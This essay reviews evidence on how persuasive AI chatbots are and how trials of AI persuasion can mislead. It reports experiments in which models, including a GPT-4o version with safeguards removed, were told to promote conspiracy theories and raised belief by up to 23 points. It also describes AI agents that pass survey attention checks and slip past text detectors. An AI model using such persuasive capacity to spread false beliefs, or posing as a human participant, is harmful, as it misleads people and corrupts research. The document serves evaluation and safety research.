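In their 2024 study, Maier and colleagues did this for 32 trials by the Office of Evaluation Sciences, the nudge unit that works with American federal agencies and publishes its plans. In 30 of the 32, the final report either gave the main outcome as planned or disclosed the change. The rest of the reporting was much looser:

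- 28 of the 32 plans gave no sample size, which leaves researchers free to stop collecting data once a result is significant. Many of these trials used existing records, where a sample size may not apply.
- 6 of the 32 plans didn't specify which background characteristics the analysis would adjust for.
- 14 of the 22 reports that had promised extra checks on the main result left out the outcome of those checks.
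- 13 of the 29 that had promised secondary analyses left them out.

Maier and colleagues also reanalysed the 126 nudge-unit trials. Their best-fitting model, which assumed that some negative results were missing, received 75% of the statistical weight, against 25% for a similar model with no selection. They call this suggestive rather than conclusive. Even a complete list of trials may therefore omit some results from within those trials. Preregistration seems to protect the main outcome from selective reporting fairly well, but other outcomes rather poorly.

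The thresholds OpenAI registered for its study of GPT-4o's text were also of little use to outsiders, because the company did not publish basic details of the trial.

In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study before anyone knows the result, so a null finding can't prevent publication. If this removed all selection by significance, simulations by DellaVigna and Linos suggest that the average effect in the academic trials would fall from 7.3 points to 3.8. The real benefit would be smaller, since researchers could still send their less promising ideas elsewhere or never submit them. The format suits academic work on persuasion, but a developer that must decide within weeks whether to release a model can't wait for peer review.

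For developers, a duty to report every trial would be more useful, and the nudge units show roughly what it could achieve. Their records were not missing results just below the significance threshold, and the effect estimated from those records was one sixth the size of the one estimated from journal articles. But the duty would have to specify what a report contains. For three nudges, the units had recorded only that the result was not significant. DellaVigna and Linos recovered two of the estimates from a chart and had to enter the third as zero, according to their supplement.

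A workable rule would make developers register each trial before recruiting anyone, naming the model versions, the main outcome, the planned sample size and the alert threshold. Afterwards they would publish an estimate and a confidence interval for every version. If that would expose an unreleased product, they could give the results to a regulator first and publish them at launch. Developers might object that this would discourage the quick, rough tests that help them find problems early. The rule could exempt those tests, as long as developers couldn't later cite them as evidence that a model is safe.

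Someone would also have to check the reports against the plans. Maier and colleagues suggest independent audits, with small cash rewards for anyone who finds a mismatch. For AI trials, the auditors would need access to the developer's recruitment records, because an unregistered trial would leave no plan to check.

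## Have persuasion findings held up when repeated?

Even if developers registered and reported every trial, some results would be wrong because of chance or undetected mistakes. Researchers can find such errors by repeating the work. They can rerun the original analysis on the original data, which checks the calculations, or repeat the procedure with new participants, which checks whether the first result was a fluke. They can also test the same idea in a different way, such as with another task or another measure of persuasion. If the new test doesn't support the idea, it is often hard to tell whether the idea was wrong or the test was poor.

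### Persuasion between people

In 1983 the psychologists John Cacioppo, Richard Petty and Katherine Morris reported an experiment in which students read strong or weak arguments for a university policy. The strong arguments had a bigger advantage over the weak ones among students who enjoyed thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The finding supported an influential theory that good arguments persuade people only if they think about them.

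Ebersole and colleagues (2016) failed to find this pattern in Many Labs 3, a project that tested ten well-known psychological effects on 2,696 students at 20 sites and 737 people online. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) blamed the procedure. They ran the Many Labs 3 version alongside one closer to the original experiment, and found the pattern only in the closer version.

Ebersole and colleagues (2017) repeated Luttrell and colleagues' comparison of the Many Labs 3 procedure with one closer to the original study, testing 1,219 people at nine sites. The closer version produced the original pattern, but the effect was much weaker than Luttrell and colleagues had found and not significantly stronger than with the Many Labs 3 version. The original effect is probably real but small. It is still unclear whether the procedure explains why Many Labs 3 failed to find it.

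A much worse failure came to light in 2015. Michael LaCour and Donald Green had reported in *Science* that a single conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser increased support for same-sex marriage, and that the effect lasted nine months. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tried to run a similar study in Florida, but far fewer people answered their survey than LaCour had reported for his. They contacted the survey company LaCour had supposedly used, whose staff knew nothing of the project. With Peter Aronow, they showed that the initial opinions in LaCour's data closely matched those in an unrelated national survey, and that the later changes looked like random noise added by a computer.

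Green, who had not collected the data, asked for a retraction, and *Science* retracted the paper within days. LaCour admitted making false statements about the study's funding and its payments to participants. He stood by the findings but never produced the original data, which were almost certainly invented. Broockman and Kalla discovered this because they tried to repeat the procedure. Checking the calculations alone could not have revealed it, because invented data give the same answer every time.

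Broockman and Kalla (2016) then ran a real experiment, sending 56 canvassers to the homes of 501 voters in Miami to talk about either prejudice against transgender people or, as a baseline, recycling. The conversations about prejudice lasted about ten minutes and reduced it for at least three months. The effect didn't depend on whether the canvasser was transgender, whereas LaCour and Green had reported lasting effects only from gay canvassers. The idea that a short conversation can durably reduce prejudice was therefore right, although the first evidence for it was worthless.

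Election campaigns have had much less success. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. Campaigns sometimes changed minds when they contacted people long before the election and researchers measured opinion immediately, but those effects faded before the election. Most AI trials also measure opinion within minutes of the conversation, so they could find a large effect even if the AI would have no effect on an election.

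### Can a conversation with AI weaken conspiracy beliefs?

The most frequently repeated AI persuasion experiment tested whether a chatbot could reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against the theory in three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average. In the control group, where people talked to the chatbot about subjects such as cats and dogs, it fell by about 1%, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The effect was still present after ten days and after two months.

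The effect sizes in the two experiments were 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, which is very large for persuasion research. The choice of participants probably accounts for part of this. The method admits only people who rate their belief at 50 or above on a 100-point scale, so the first ratings have a small standard deviation. In a later experiment with the same method, an effect of 13 points came to 0.88 standard deviations. With the 25-point standard deviation from the invented trial about charging drivers, the same effect would have been 0.52 standard deviations.

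By June 2026 *Science* had published a formal warning about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset, and that the researchers hadn't applied their screening rules as the paper described, so others had trouble reproducing some of the published numbers. Costello and colleagues posted corrected data that September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, down from 2,190 in the original abstract, and the average reduction is still about 20%.

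Costello and colleagues' finding has held up in new experiments, despite errors in their calculations. LaCour's findings, by contrast, had no real data behind them, though his calculations could have passed any check.

The same three researchers repeated the procedure twice in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). In one experiment, with a GPT-4 model and no control group, average belief fell 14%, from 80.5 to 69.6. In the other, with the newer GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points, or 18%, compared with 1.4 points in a control group.

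Costello and colleagues also tested why the method works by changing one feature of the GPT-4 experiment at a time. When they told the model to persuade people without facts or reasoning, the drop shrank from 10.9 points to 3.8. Other changes, such as shorter replies or presenting the conversation as a debate, made no detectable difference. But each comparison had 80% power only for a difference of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect, so the experiment can't rule out that these features matter too.

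Costello, Pennycook and Rand have also worked with other colleagues to extend the method:

- Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, ran an experiment with 955 people and found that the conversations worked equally well when participants thought they were talking to a human.
- Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, reduced belief in election fraud in two experiments with 1,802 Republicans. The AI did better than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect.
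- Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, applied the method to theories about Jews.
- Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, applied it to theories about events that were still unfolding.

This work makes it very unlikely that the findings are a fluke. It is weaker evidence against a flaw in the method, because a team that reuses its own screening rules and analysis code can repeat the same mistake in every study.

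### What happened when other teams tried it

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent replication by researchers at universities in the Netherlands and Germany. They recruited 554 British and American adults with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0. Conspiracy belief fell by 7.1 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and rose by 0.8 in the control group, a difference of 7.9 points (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 10.4).

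The effect was clearly in the same direction as the original result, but it was 5.2 points smaller than the 13.1 points that Costello and colleagues found with GPT-5.2. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The difference in topic may explain the gap, since people who distrust a vaccine have more at stake than people with a theory about the Kennedy assassination. The experiments also used different models, and Ballot and colleagues had a second AI rewrite every reply in a more human style, which made the replies less polite.

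Ballot and colleagues also told some participants that they were talking to a person, such as a trainee journalist. The effect in this group was 13.8 points, nearly twice as large, which conflicts with the result from Boissin and colleagues. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of chatbots, especially on health. But they also removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of that group. Those people may have been harder to persuade in general, and the other groups had no equivalent exclusion. The people removed differed little from those kept on the traits the researchers measured, but they could still have differed in gullibility.

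A second independent team says it has reproduced the results. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had done so in two experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). They have not published sample sizes or effect estimates, so this adds only a little to the evidence.

### The same method can strengthen conspiracy beliefs

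In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. The researchers corrected any false claims afterwards. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, and the fourth randomly assigned people to one of four newer models.

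| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory, in points | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the researchers told GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6%. Average belief fell by 14 points.

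None of the four experiments had a control group without persuasion. Randomisation therefore gives stronger evidence for the gap between arguing for and arguing against, which was 25.7 points in the first experiment, than for the effect of either one alone. Treating 13.6 points as the effect of arguing in favour assumes that belief would otherwise have stayed the same. Belief barely changed in the control groups of the earlier experiments, but those people were convinced believers, and undecided people may drift more. A change as large as 23 points is hard to explain as drift.

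The instruction to be accurate worked partly because GPT-4o sometimes couldn't make an honest case. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it made no argument for the theory. In the rest, its effect was about a third smaller than the standard version's, but it still raised belief somewhat by selecting true facts that gave a misleading impression.

The corrections also worked. In the first experiment, they lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. That is reassuring for the participants' sake, but a real propagandist wouldn't provide a correction.

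### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for candidates in national elections. In the United States, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, models moved voters who favoured the other side by around 10 points.

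Finding an effect in three countries makes it less likely that the result depends on one electorate or one pair of candidates. But the work came from one team, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand were again among the authors. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, points out that the author list also overlaps with that of the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so those two large studies aren't fully independent. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) provide some outside support. In *Hidden Persuaders*, they found that American voters moved towards Joe Biden, then Trump's expected opponent, after discussing the two men with models that had no instruction to persuade.

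These results don't contradict the average effect of zero that Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact. Lin and colleagues measured how people rated the candidates after a conversation, while the campaign experiments mostly tested whether a doorstep visit or a leaflet changed people's choice at an election. AI may be better than a leaflet at changing that choice, but to show that it changes votes, researchers would have to measure its effects at the election itself.

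### AI against human persuaders

Early evidence that AI persuades better than people was weak. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 had no significant advantage over human opponents when it lacked personal information about the participants. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; often cited as Schoenegger and colleagues, after an earlier version) reports a harder test, in which human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Participants took a quiz while a model or a person tried to talk them into a right or a wrong answer.

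In the first experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than the human persuaders whether it argued for right or wrong answers. In the second, DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than them only when it argued for wrong answers. The models' advantage shrank as the quiz went on. Liu and colleagues suggested that the models were more persuasive because their wording expressed more conviction.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tested the idea on political opinions, paying their ordinary human persuaders on the same terms as in the quiz experiment. The AI beat those people by 8.2 points, which shows that its advantage isn't limited to quizzes or to one research team. The results didn't support the proposed explanation that the advantage comes from emphatic language. The AI in these experiments used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, and adjusting for such language didn't reduce its lead.

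Hackenburg and colleagues instead attribute the AI's advantage over the debaters to the amount of information it gave. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they slowed it down and limited its messages to the length of a debater's, it made about 12, and its advantage disappeared. False claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones. The emphasis on facts fits the conspiracy experiments, where telling the model not to use facts removed most of the effect.

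The researchers also gave 43 elite debaters who had lost to the AI two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against it and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, professional canvassers from a British fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, trailed it by 5.9 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two experiments was above the AI's average.

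The last experiment measured donations, using canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. People who talked to the AI gave 21p more of their £1 bonus than the control group, while people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more. The canvassers had to type, which isn't how they usually work, so the result doesn't show that the AI would outperform them at their usual job.

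In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 people who rated their political opinions a second time, mostly about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Costello and colleagues had found that AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs showed no such fading after two months. The difference may come from the longer wait, or people may hear more opposing arguments about politics than about conspiracy theories.

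### A failed replication or a different model?

Medical researchers usually repeat a trial with the same drug, but researchers who repeat an AI trial tend to use a newer model, because the original is often out of date by then. If they get a different result, the original finding may have been wrong, or the new model may be better or worse at persuading people.

A team that used only GPT-5.2 to repeat the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories would have found that belief fell, and might have wrongly concluded that the original finding didn't replicate. Costello and colleagues avoided this mistake by randomly assigning people to different models within one experiment, so the difference between models can't come from the participants or the procedure. Claude raised belief by 23 points, while GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14.

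Replicators can separate the two explanations by including the original model as an extra arm in the new trial. The change in the result then splits into two parts:

new result − original result = (new model − old model, both in the new trial) + (old model in the new trial − old model in the original trial)

The first bracket measures the difference between the models. The second contains everything else, including chance, different participants and flaws in either trial. Suppose the old model originally moved opinion by 10 points compared with a neutral chat:

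| New model in the new trial | Old model in the new trial | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | The original result holds, and the new model is less persuasive |
| 6 | 6 | The models are equal, and the original estimate was too high or conditions have changed |
| 10 | 6 | The new model is more persuasive, and the original estimate was too high or conditions have changed |

Without the extra arm, researchers would see only the first column, so they couldn't tell the top two rows apart and would mistake the bottom row for a perfect replication.

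The second bracket is harder to estimate than the first. Suppose every arm has 500 people and precision matches that of the invented trial after adjustment for first ratings. The new trial could then reliably detect a difference of about 2.7 points between the models. Comparing the old model's effect across the two trials involves four arms, so that comparison could reliably detect only a change of about 3.8 points or more. If the original trial was much smaller, the second bracket will be too imprecise to show whether the original estimate was right.

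Including the old model in a new trial also can't show why conditions changed. If people have become warier of chatbots, as Ballot and colleagues suggest, the old model will be less persuasive today even if the original estimate was correct. Repeating the trial with the original topics and the same kind of participants narrows the possible explanations, but it can't recreate the public as it was in 2024.

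Academics can struggle to keep using the old model, because companies withdraw models and sometimes update them without changing the name. The two versions of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues compared in 2025 differed by 3.5 points. A model with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is a safer reference because researchers can store an exact copy. Developers can avoid this problem with their own models by keeping the weights, instructions and settings from one trial to the next, though they would also need to pay for one more group of participants.

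Repeating a trial with exactly the same model doesn't give participants exactly the same treatment. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, point out that researchers usually write only a short set of instructions, and that every conversation then develops differently. In transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy experiments, they found participants who dismissed the chatbot as naive for trusting official sources. A new sample with more such people would produce different conversations as well as different ratings.

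Researchers should report how often the model did what they asked, because a weak result can mean either that its arguments failed to persuade or that it refused to make them. The difference matters for safety decisions, since someone may find a way around the refusals. Testing a version of GPT-4o without safeguards was useful for this reason, although the standard version complied just as often.

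### Which findings have other teams confirmed?

| Finding | Support from separate teams | Repeated by the same team |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI shifts stated opinions on policy | Yes: Hackenburg and colleagues, DiGiuseppe and Robison, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Yes |
| AI can weaken conspiracy beliefs | Yes: Ballot and colleagues, and Nyhan's unpublished experiments | Yes, many times |
| AI persuades better than ordinary people with a financial incentive | Yes: Liu and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues, on different tasks | Yes, though DeepSeek v3 won only with wrong answers |
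| AI can strengthen conspiracy beliefs | No direct replication | Yes, in four experiments |
| AI that argues for a candidate shifts voters' preferences | No direct replication | Yes, in three countries |
| AI persuades better than debaters and professional canvassers | No | Yes |
| AI raises more in donations than professional canvassers | No | No |
| Telling a model to be accurate makes it worse at promoting conspiracy theories | No | No |

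The quiz experiments give the fourth finding some indirect support, because a separate team's models persuaded people to give wrong answers. But the findings that matter most for judging danger, such as models beating experts and affecting real behaviour, have been tested least by other teams. These findings come from large, preregistered experiments, so they are unlikely to be flukes, but a second team might well find larger or smaller effects.

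The independent teams also use many of the same methods. Ballot and colleagues adapted one of their prompts from Boissin and colleagues, and nearly all of these researchers pay members of online panels to rate their beliefs before and after a typed conversation. If that procedure distorts people's answers, each replication will repeat the distortion.

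## What can mislead even a large trial?

Recruiting more people doesn't correct a flaw in a trial's procedure. If the flaw adds 3 points to the estimate, it does so whether 400 or 400,000 people take part, and the larger trial only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number.

### People who quit before the second rating

Randomisation makes the groups comparable at the start of a trial, but researchers can usually compare only those who finish. A ten-minute argument with a chatbot gives people more reasons to quit than a short text does, and those who quit probably differ from those who stay.

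Suppose the team from the invented trial assigns 200 people to a chat in favour of charging drivers and 200 to a short text, and neither changes anyone's mind. In each group, 40 people hate the idea and rate it 20, while the other 160 rate it 60, so both groups average 52. Everyone finishes the text, but 20 of the people who hate the idea get annoyed with the chatbot and leave. The 180 who finish the chat average 55.6, so the chat appears 3.6 points more persuasive than the text.

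Adjusting for first ratings would catch this error, because the people who left had low first ratings. It wouldn't help if they had started at the same rating as everyone else but were more stubborn. The team could handle the missing ratings in several ways:

| Method | Assumption | Estimated effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the people who quit | They resemble those who stayed | 3.6 |
| Reuse their first ratings | The chat would not have moved them | 0 |
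| Lee bounds | Anyone who finishes the chat would also have finished the text | 0 to 4.4 |
| Worst-case bounds | None: they might have given any rating from 0 to 100 | −2 to 8 |

To calculate Lee bounds, the team removes people from the arm that kept more of them until both arms have kept the same share. Here it removes the 20 people with the lowest ratings from the text arm, then repeats the calculation removing the 20 with the highest ratings instead. The two results bound the effect on people who would finish whichever version they were given. Sampling error widens the range.

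Costello and colleagues used the second and third methods in their experiments on unfolding conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, 32 people quit the debunking chat, 3 quit a chat about cats and dogs, and nobody quit a list of facts. Half of the participants were assigned to the debunking chat and a quarter to each of the other groups, so the dropout rates were roughly 8%, 2% and 0%. Both chats had the same minimum number of rounds, so length alone probably doesn't explain the gap between them. People may dislike being contradicted. The bounds still showed a clear effect on people's belief in their own theories compared with the chat about cats and dogs, but compared with the list of facts, the confidence interval around the bounds included zero.

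Reusing participants' first ratings when later ones are missing pulls the estimated effect towards zero. This is cautious when researchers want to show that a chatbot works, but in a safety trial it makes a dangerous model look less persuasive than it is. A developer should therefore look at the upper bound on the effect.

Small differences in dropout between groups can shift a trial's result by a few points, but they can't create a very large effect. In the GPT-5.2 experiment on conspiracy beliefs, Costello and colleagues lost 5.1% of the people in the persuasive chat and 2.4% of the control group, partly because some calls to the AI failed. Even if the extra dropouts would all have answered 80 points away from the average, losing them would shift the result by only about 2 points, compared with an effect of 13.1. An error of that size could easily hide or create a difference between two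 similar models, though, if one of them crashed or annoyed people more often.

Dropout can be higher in the baseline group than in the AI group. In two of the four 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, people quit more often when their partner was human than when it was an AI. The Lee bounds on the AI's lead, which account for uneven dropout, stayed above zero.

A significance test is a poor way to rule out unequal dropout. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), British adults talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far, while a control group recorded a short statement of their own views. Of the 870 people who passed the first attention check, 254 (29%) are missing from the analysis. A test for unequal dropout gave a p-value of 0.064, which the researchers read as no evidence that dropout differed between arms. But if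 the four arms started out equal in size, about 75% of the control group were included in the analysis, compared with 63% of those whose chatbot argued that feminism has gone too far. Technical faults may explain many of the losses, since 107 of the missing people never opened the chat application.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that one arm lost 11.6% of its participants, compared with 7.9% of the control group. To check whether this difference had skewed their main analysis, the researchers repeated it without that arm and got nearly the same result.

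Preventing dropout is better still. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could stop after two turns and still receive their full fee, so a bored participant had little reason to abandon the study. Researchers can also check that everyone's chat window works before assigning them to an arm, and offer dropouts a small payment to answer the last question.

### People who answer to please

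Participants who rate a proposed charge on drivers, hear a chatbot argue for it, and then see the same question again can guess what the researchers hope to find. Some may raise their rating out of politeness, which psychologists call a demand effect.

Participants may give the answers they think researchers want. Researchers have measured this effect by telling participants what results they expect. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random selection of them the purpose. This didn't change the results, and even paying people to give the expected answers didn't consistently change them. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, hinted to some people that they expected high answers and to others low ones. Across 11 standard tasks,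 the hints changed answers by an average of 0.13 standard deviations.

On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.13 standard deviations is about 3 points. An error of that size would matter a great deal for the invented trial's effect of 5 points, but much less for an effect of 13 points. The error should largely cancel out when a trial compares two models, because both groups can guess the trial's purpose equally well.

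In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial of AI labels, opinion moved only half as far when people saw the instructions telling the chatbot to change their minds. This is somewhat reassuring, because people who wanted to please the researchers should have moved further. But some may have wanted to prove that a machine couldn't manipulate them.

A rating can also change because people become more candid, even if their opinion stays the same. Frantzi and colleagues point out that people with anti-feminist views may have felt freer to express them after talking to a chatbot that shared them. People who remember their first rating may also repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide a real change. The researchers tried to make the first rating less memorable by asking about feminism only once beforehand and adding questions about social media and climate change.

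Participants are less likely to act persuaded out of politeness when it costs them real money, so donations are a useful second outcome. Researchers can also ask about the topic again weeks later, in a survey that doesn't mention the conversation. The most direct remedy is to randomly assign participants to receive opposite hints about what the researchers expect to find, as De Quidt and colleagues did, and report how much the estimate changes.

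### Participants who use chatbots, or are chatbots

A member of an online panel can ask a chatbot for the answers or have an AI agent complete the whole survey. Westwood (2025, *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*) built an agent that answered surveys coherently and passed 99.8% of attention checks. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a person.

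Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected in *Reply to Westwood* that an agent that can complete a survey can't necessarily stay on a panel. It would need a credible account history and would have to get past checks on its device and its behaviour across many studies. They also criticised Westwood for withholding his code. The journal rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer. Their distinction is still sound, because Westwood tested only whether the agent could pass once it had reached the survey.

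The best measurement so far of AI use in online studies comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies. About 68% of the workers used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of the submissions. The 5% of workers who used it most produced 64% of the assisted submissions.

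That 1% may be too low for persuasion trials. The researchers couldn't see whether workers used other chatbots, and they found more AI assistance in longer and better-paid studies. More than half of the assisted submissions used AI for personal answers, such as attitudes and preferences. The rate may be much higher on other panels. In surveys of 250 people in total, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found AI-assisted answers from under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

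Participants who let an AI answer for them can bias a trial in either direction. Suppose a chatbot moves real people by 5 points and 4% of participants use an AI to answer. If the AI's ratings don't change, the estimate falls to 4.8 points. If the AI responds as if persuaded and its ratings rise by 30 points, the estimate rises to 6. Sehgal and colleagues cite simulations that show bias in both directions. In one, 10% AI assistance reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, while in another, 4.4% assistance inflated an effect by 2.3 percentage points.

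DiGiuseppe and Robison used two filters to exclude AI agents from their trial of warnings about ChatGPT's political bias. They removed anyone who reported being an AI agent and anyone who finished an optional programming task at the end of the survey in under seven seconds. Few people attempt such a task, but a language model can do it easily. These filters could catch a careless agent, but they would miss one that skipped optional questions, and would probably also miss a person who pasted a few survey questions into ChatGPT.

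The timing of the programming task is another weakness. Excluding people for what they do after the treatment can make the arms unequal, as dropout can, if the treatment affects that behavior. This seems unlikely here, but screening people before random assignment avoids the risk. Costello and colleagues hid an instruction for language models in an early question. It caught 3 of 976 entries in one experiment and 10 of 2,249 in the other, though a well-designed agent could ignore it.

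Text detectors aren't a reliable backup. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that detectors easily caught simple AI use but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a particular person. Video checks look more promising. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific participants passed one, compared with 17% of AI agents. But these checks can't stop a real person from asking a chatbot for help, so researchers should also record typing and pasting, as Xu and Malkin recommend.

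### When 1,000 people are worth 168

The usual formulas for the standard error treat every participant as independent evidence, which is wrong when participants share something that affects their answers. Suppose 1,000 people each read one of ten AI-written messages, with 100 readers per message. If one message is unusually persuasive, all of its readers will tend to change their views more, so the hundredth reader adds little to what the first 99 showed about AI messages in general.

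The design effect measures how much this dependence inflates the variance of the estimate. If m people read each message and the responses of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 100 readers per message and a correlation of 0.05 between responses to the same message, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. Dividing the 1,000 participants by 5.95 gives 168, so the trial is as informative as one with 168 independent people.

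| Messages | Readers per message | Total readers | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5.95 | 168 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50.95 | 196 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.45 | 690 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

With ten messages, increasing the number of readers from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the effective sample size by only 28, and no number of readers can raise it above 200. Adding messages helps far more. The reduction in effective sample size applies only to claims about messages in general. A researcher studying a campaign that plans to send exactly these ten messages can count all 1,000 readers.

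Participants in live chats don't all see the same message, but they may still discuss the same topic. Randomising people within each topic cancels out differences in how popular the topics are, but a chatbot may also be more persuasive on some topics than on others. Suppose its true effect has a standard deviation of 3 points across topics, and a trial covers six topics with 5,000 people per arm. The standard error of the average effect is 0.3 points for those six topics but about 1.3 for topics in general, and recruiting more people can't bring the second figure below 1.2.

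DiGiuseppe and Robison used six economic misconceptions and allowed for average differences between them. The strongest warning made ChatGPT less persuasive on four topics and had almost no effect on the other two, but each topic had so few people that this pattern could be chance. Their confidence interval is therefore better evidence about these six misconceptions than about political beliefs in general.

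Researchers can't measure how persuasive effects vary between topics if they test only one. Frantzi and colleagues found that GPT-4o moved opinion by 0.96 points on an 11-point scale when it argued that feminism hasn't gone far enough, but by only 0.38 points when it argued the opposite. The model may be better at defending progressive views, or good arguments for the other side may be scarcer on this topic, as the researchers acknowledge.

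In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem by using 100 political propositions and 1,501 writers, and a statistical model that allowed ratings to vary by reader, writer and proposition. Studies need similar care when many participants talk to the same human persuader, or when one person has several chats. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave each participant five conversations but based their main tests on the last one, so each participant counted only once in those tests.

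### Twelve outcomes and a false alarm

A trial may measure many outcomes, such as opinions, certainty, petition signatures and donations. If a chatbot affects none of twelve independent outcomes, each test still has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. That chance is usually lower in practice because outcomes overlap, for example when the same people sign a petition and donate.

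Researchers can correct for this by demanding smaller p-values. Suppose the three smallest of twelve p-values are 0.003, 0.0044 and 0.012, and the others are above 0.05:

| Correction | Rule | Outcomes that remain significant |
|---|---|---|
| None | Compare every p-value with 0.05 | 3 |
| Bonferroni | Compare every p-value with 0.05 ÷ 12 = 0.0042 | 1 |
| Holm | Compare the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 12, the next with 0.05 ÷ 11 and so on, stopping at the first failure | 2 |
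| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the largest p-value that is no greater than its rank × 0.05 ÷ 12, and accept it and all smaller ones | 3 |

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections both keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, and Holm never finds fewer significant outcomes than Bonferroni. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%, which suits a broad search for effects worth testing in a second trial.

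Röttger and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction to 29 measures of how readers saw a writer, and all 29 effects remained significant. Weaker results are less likely to stay significant after such a correction. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues tested eight hypotheses on two measures each. An AI adviser that had always been right changed people's confidence more than one that had been right half the time (p = 0.026), but the difference in how often the two persuaded people was not significant (p = 0.086). The confidence result would not stay significant after a Bonferroni correction for even these 16 tests, which would require a p-value of about 0.003.

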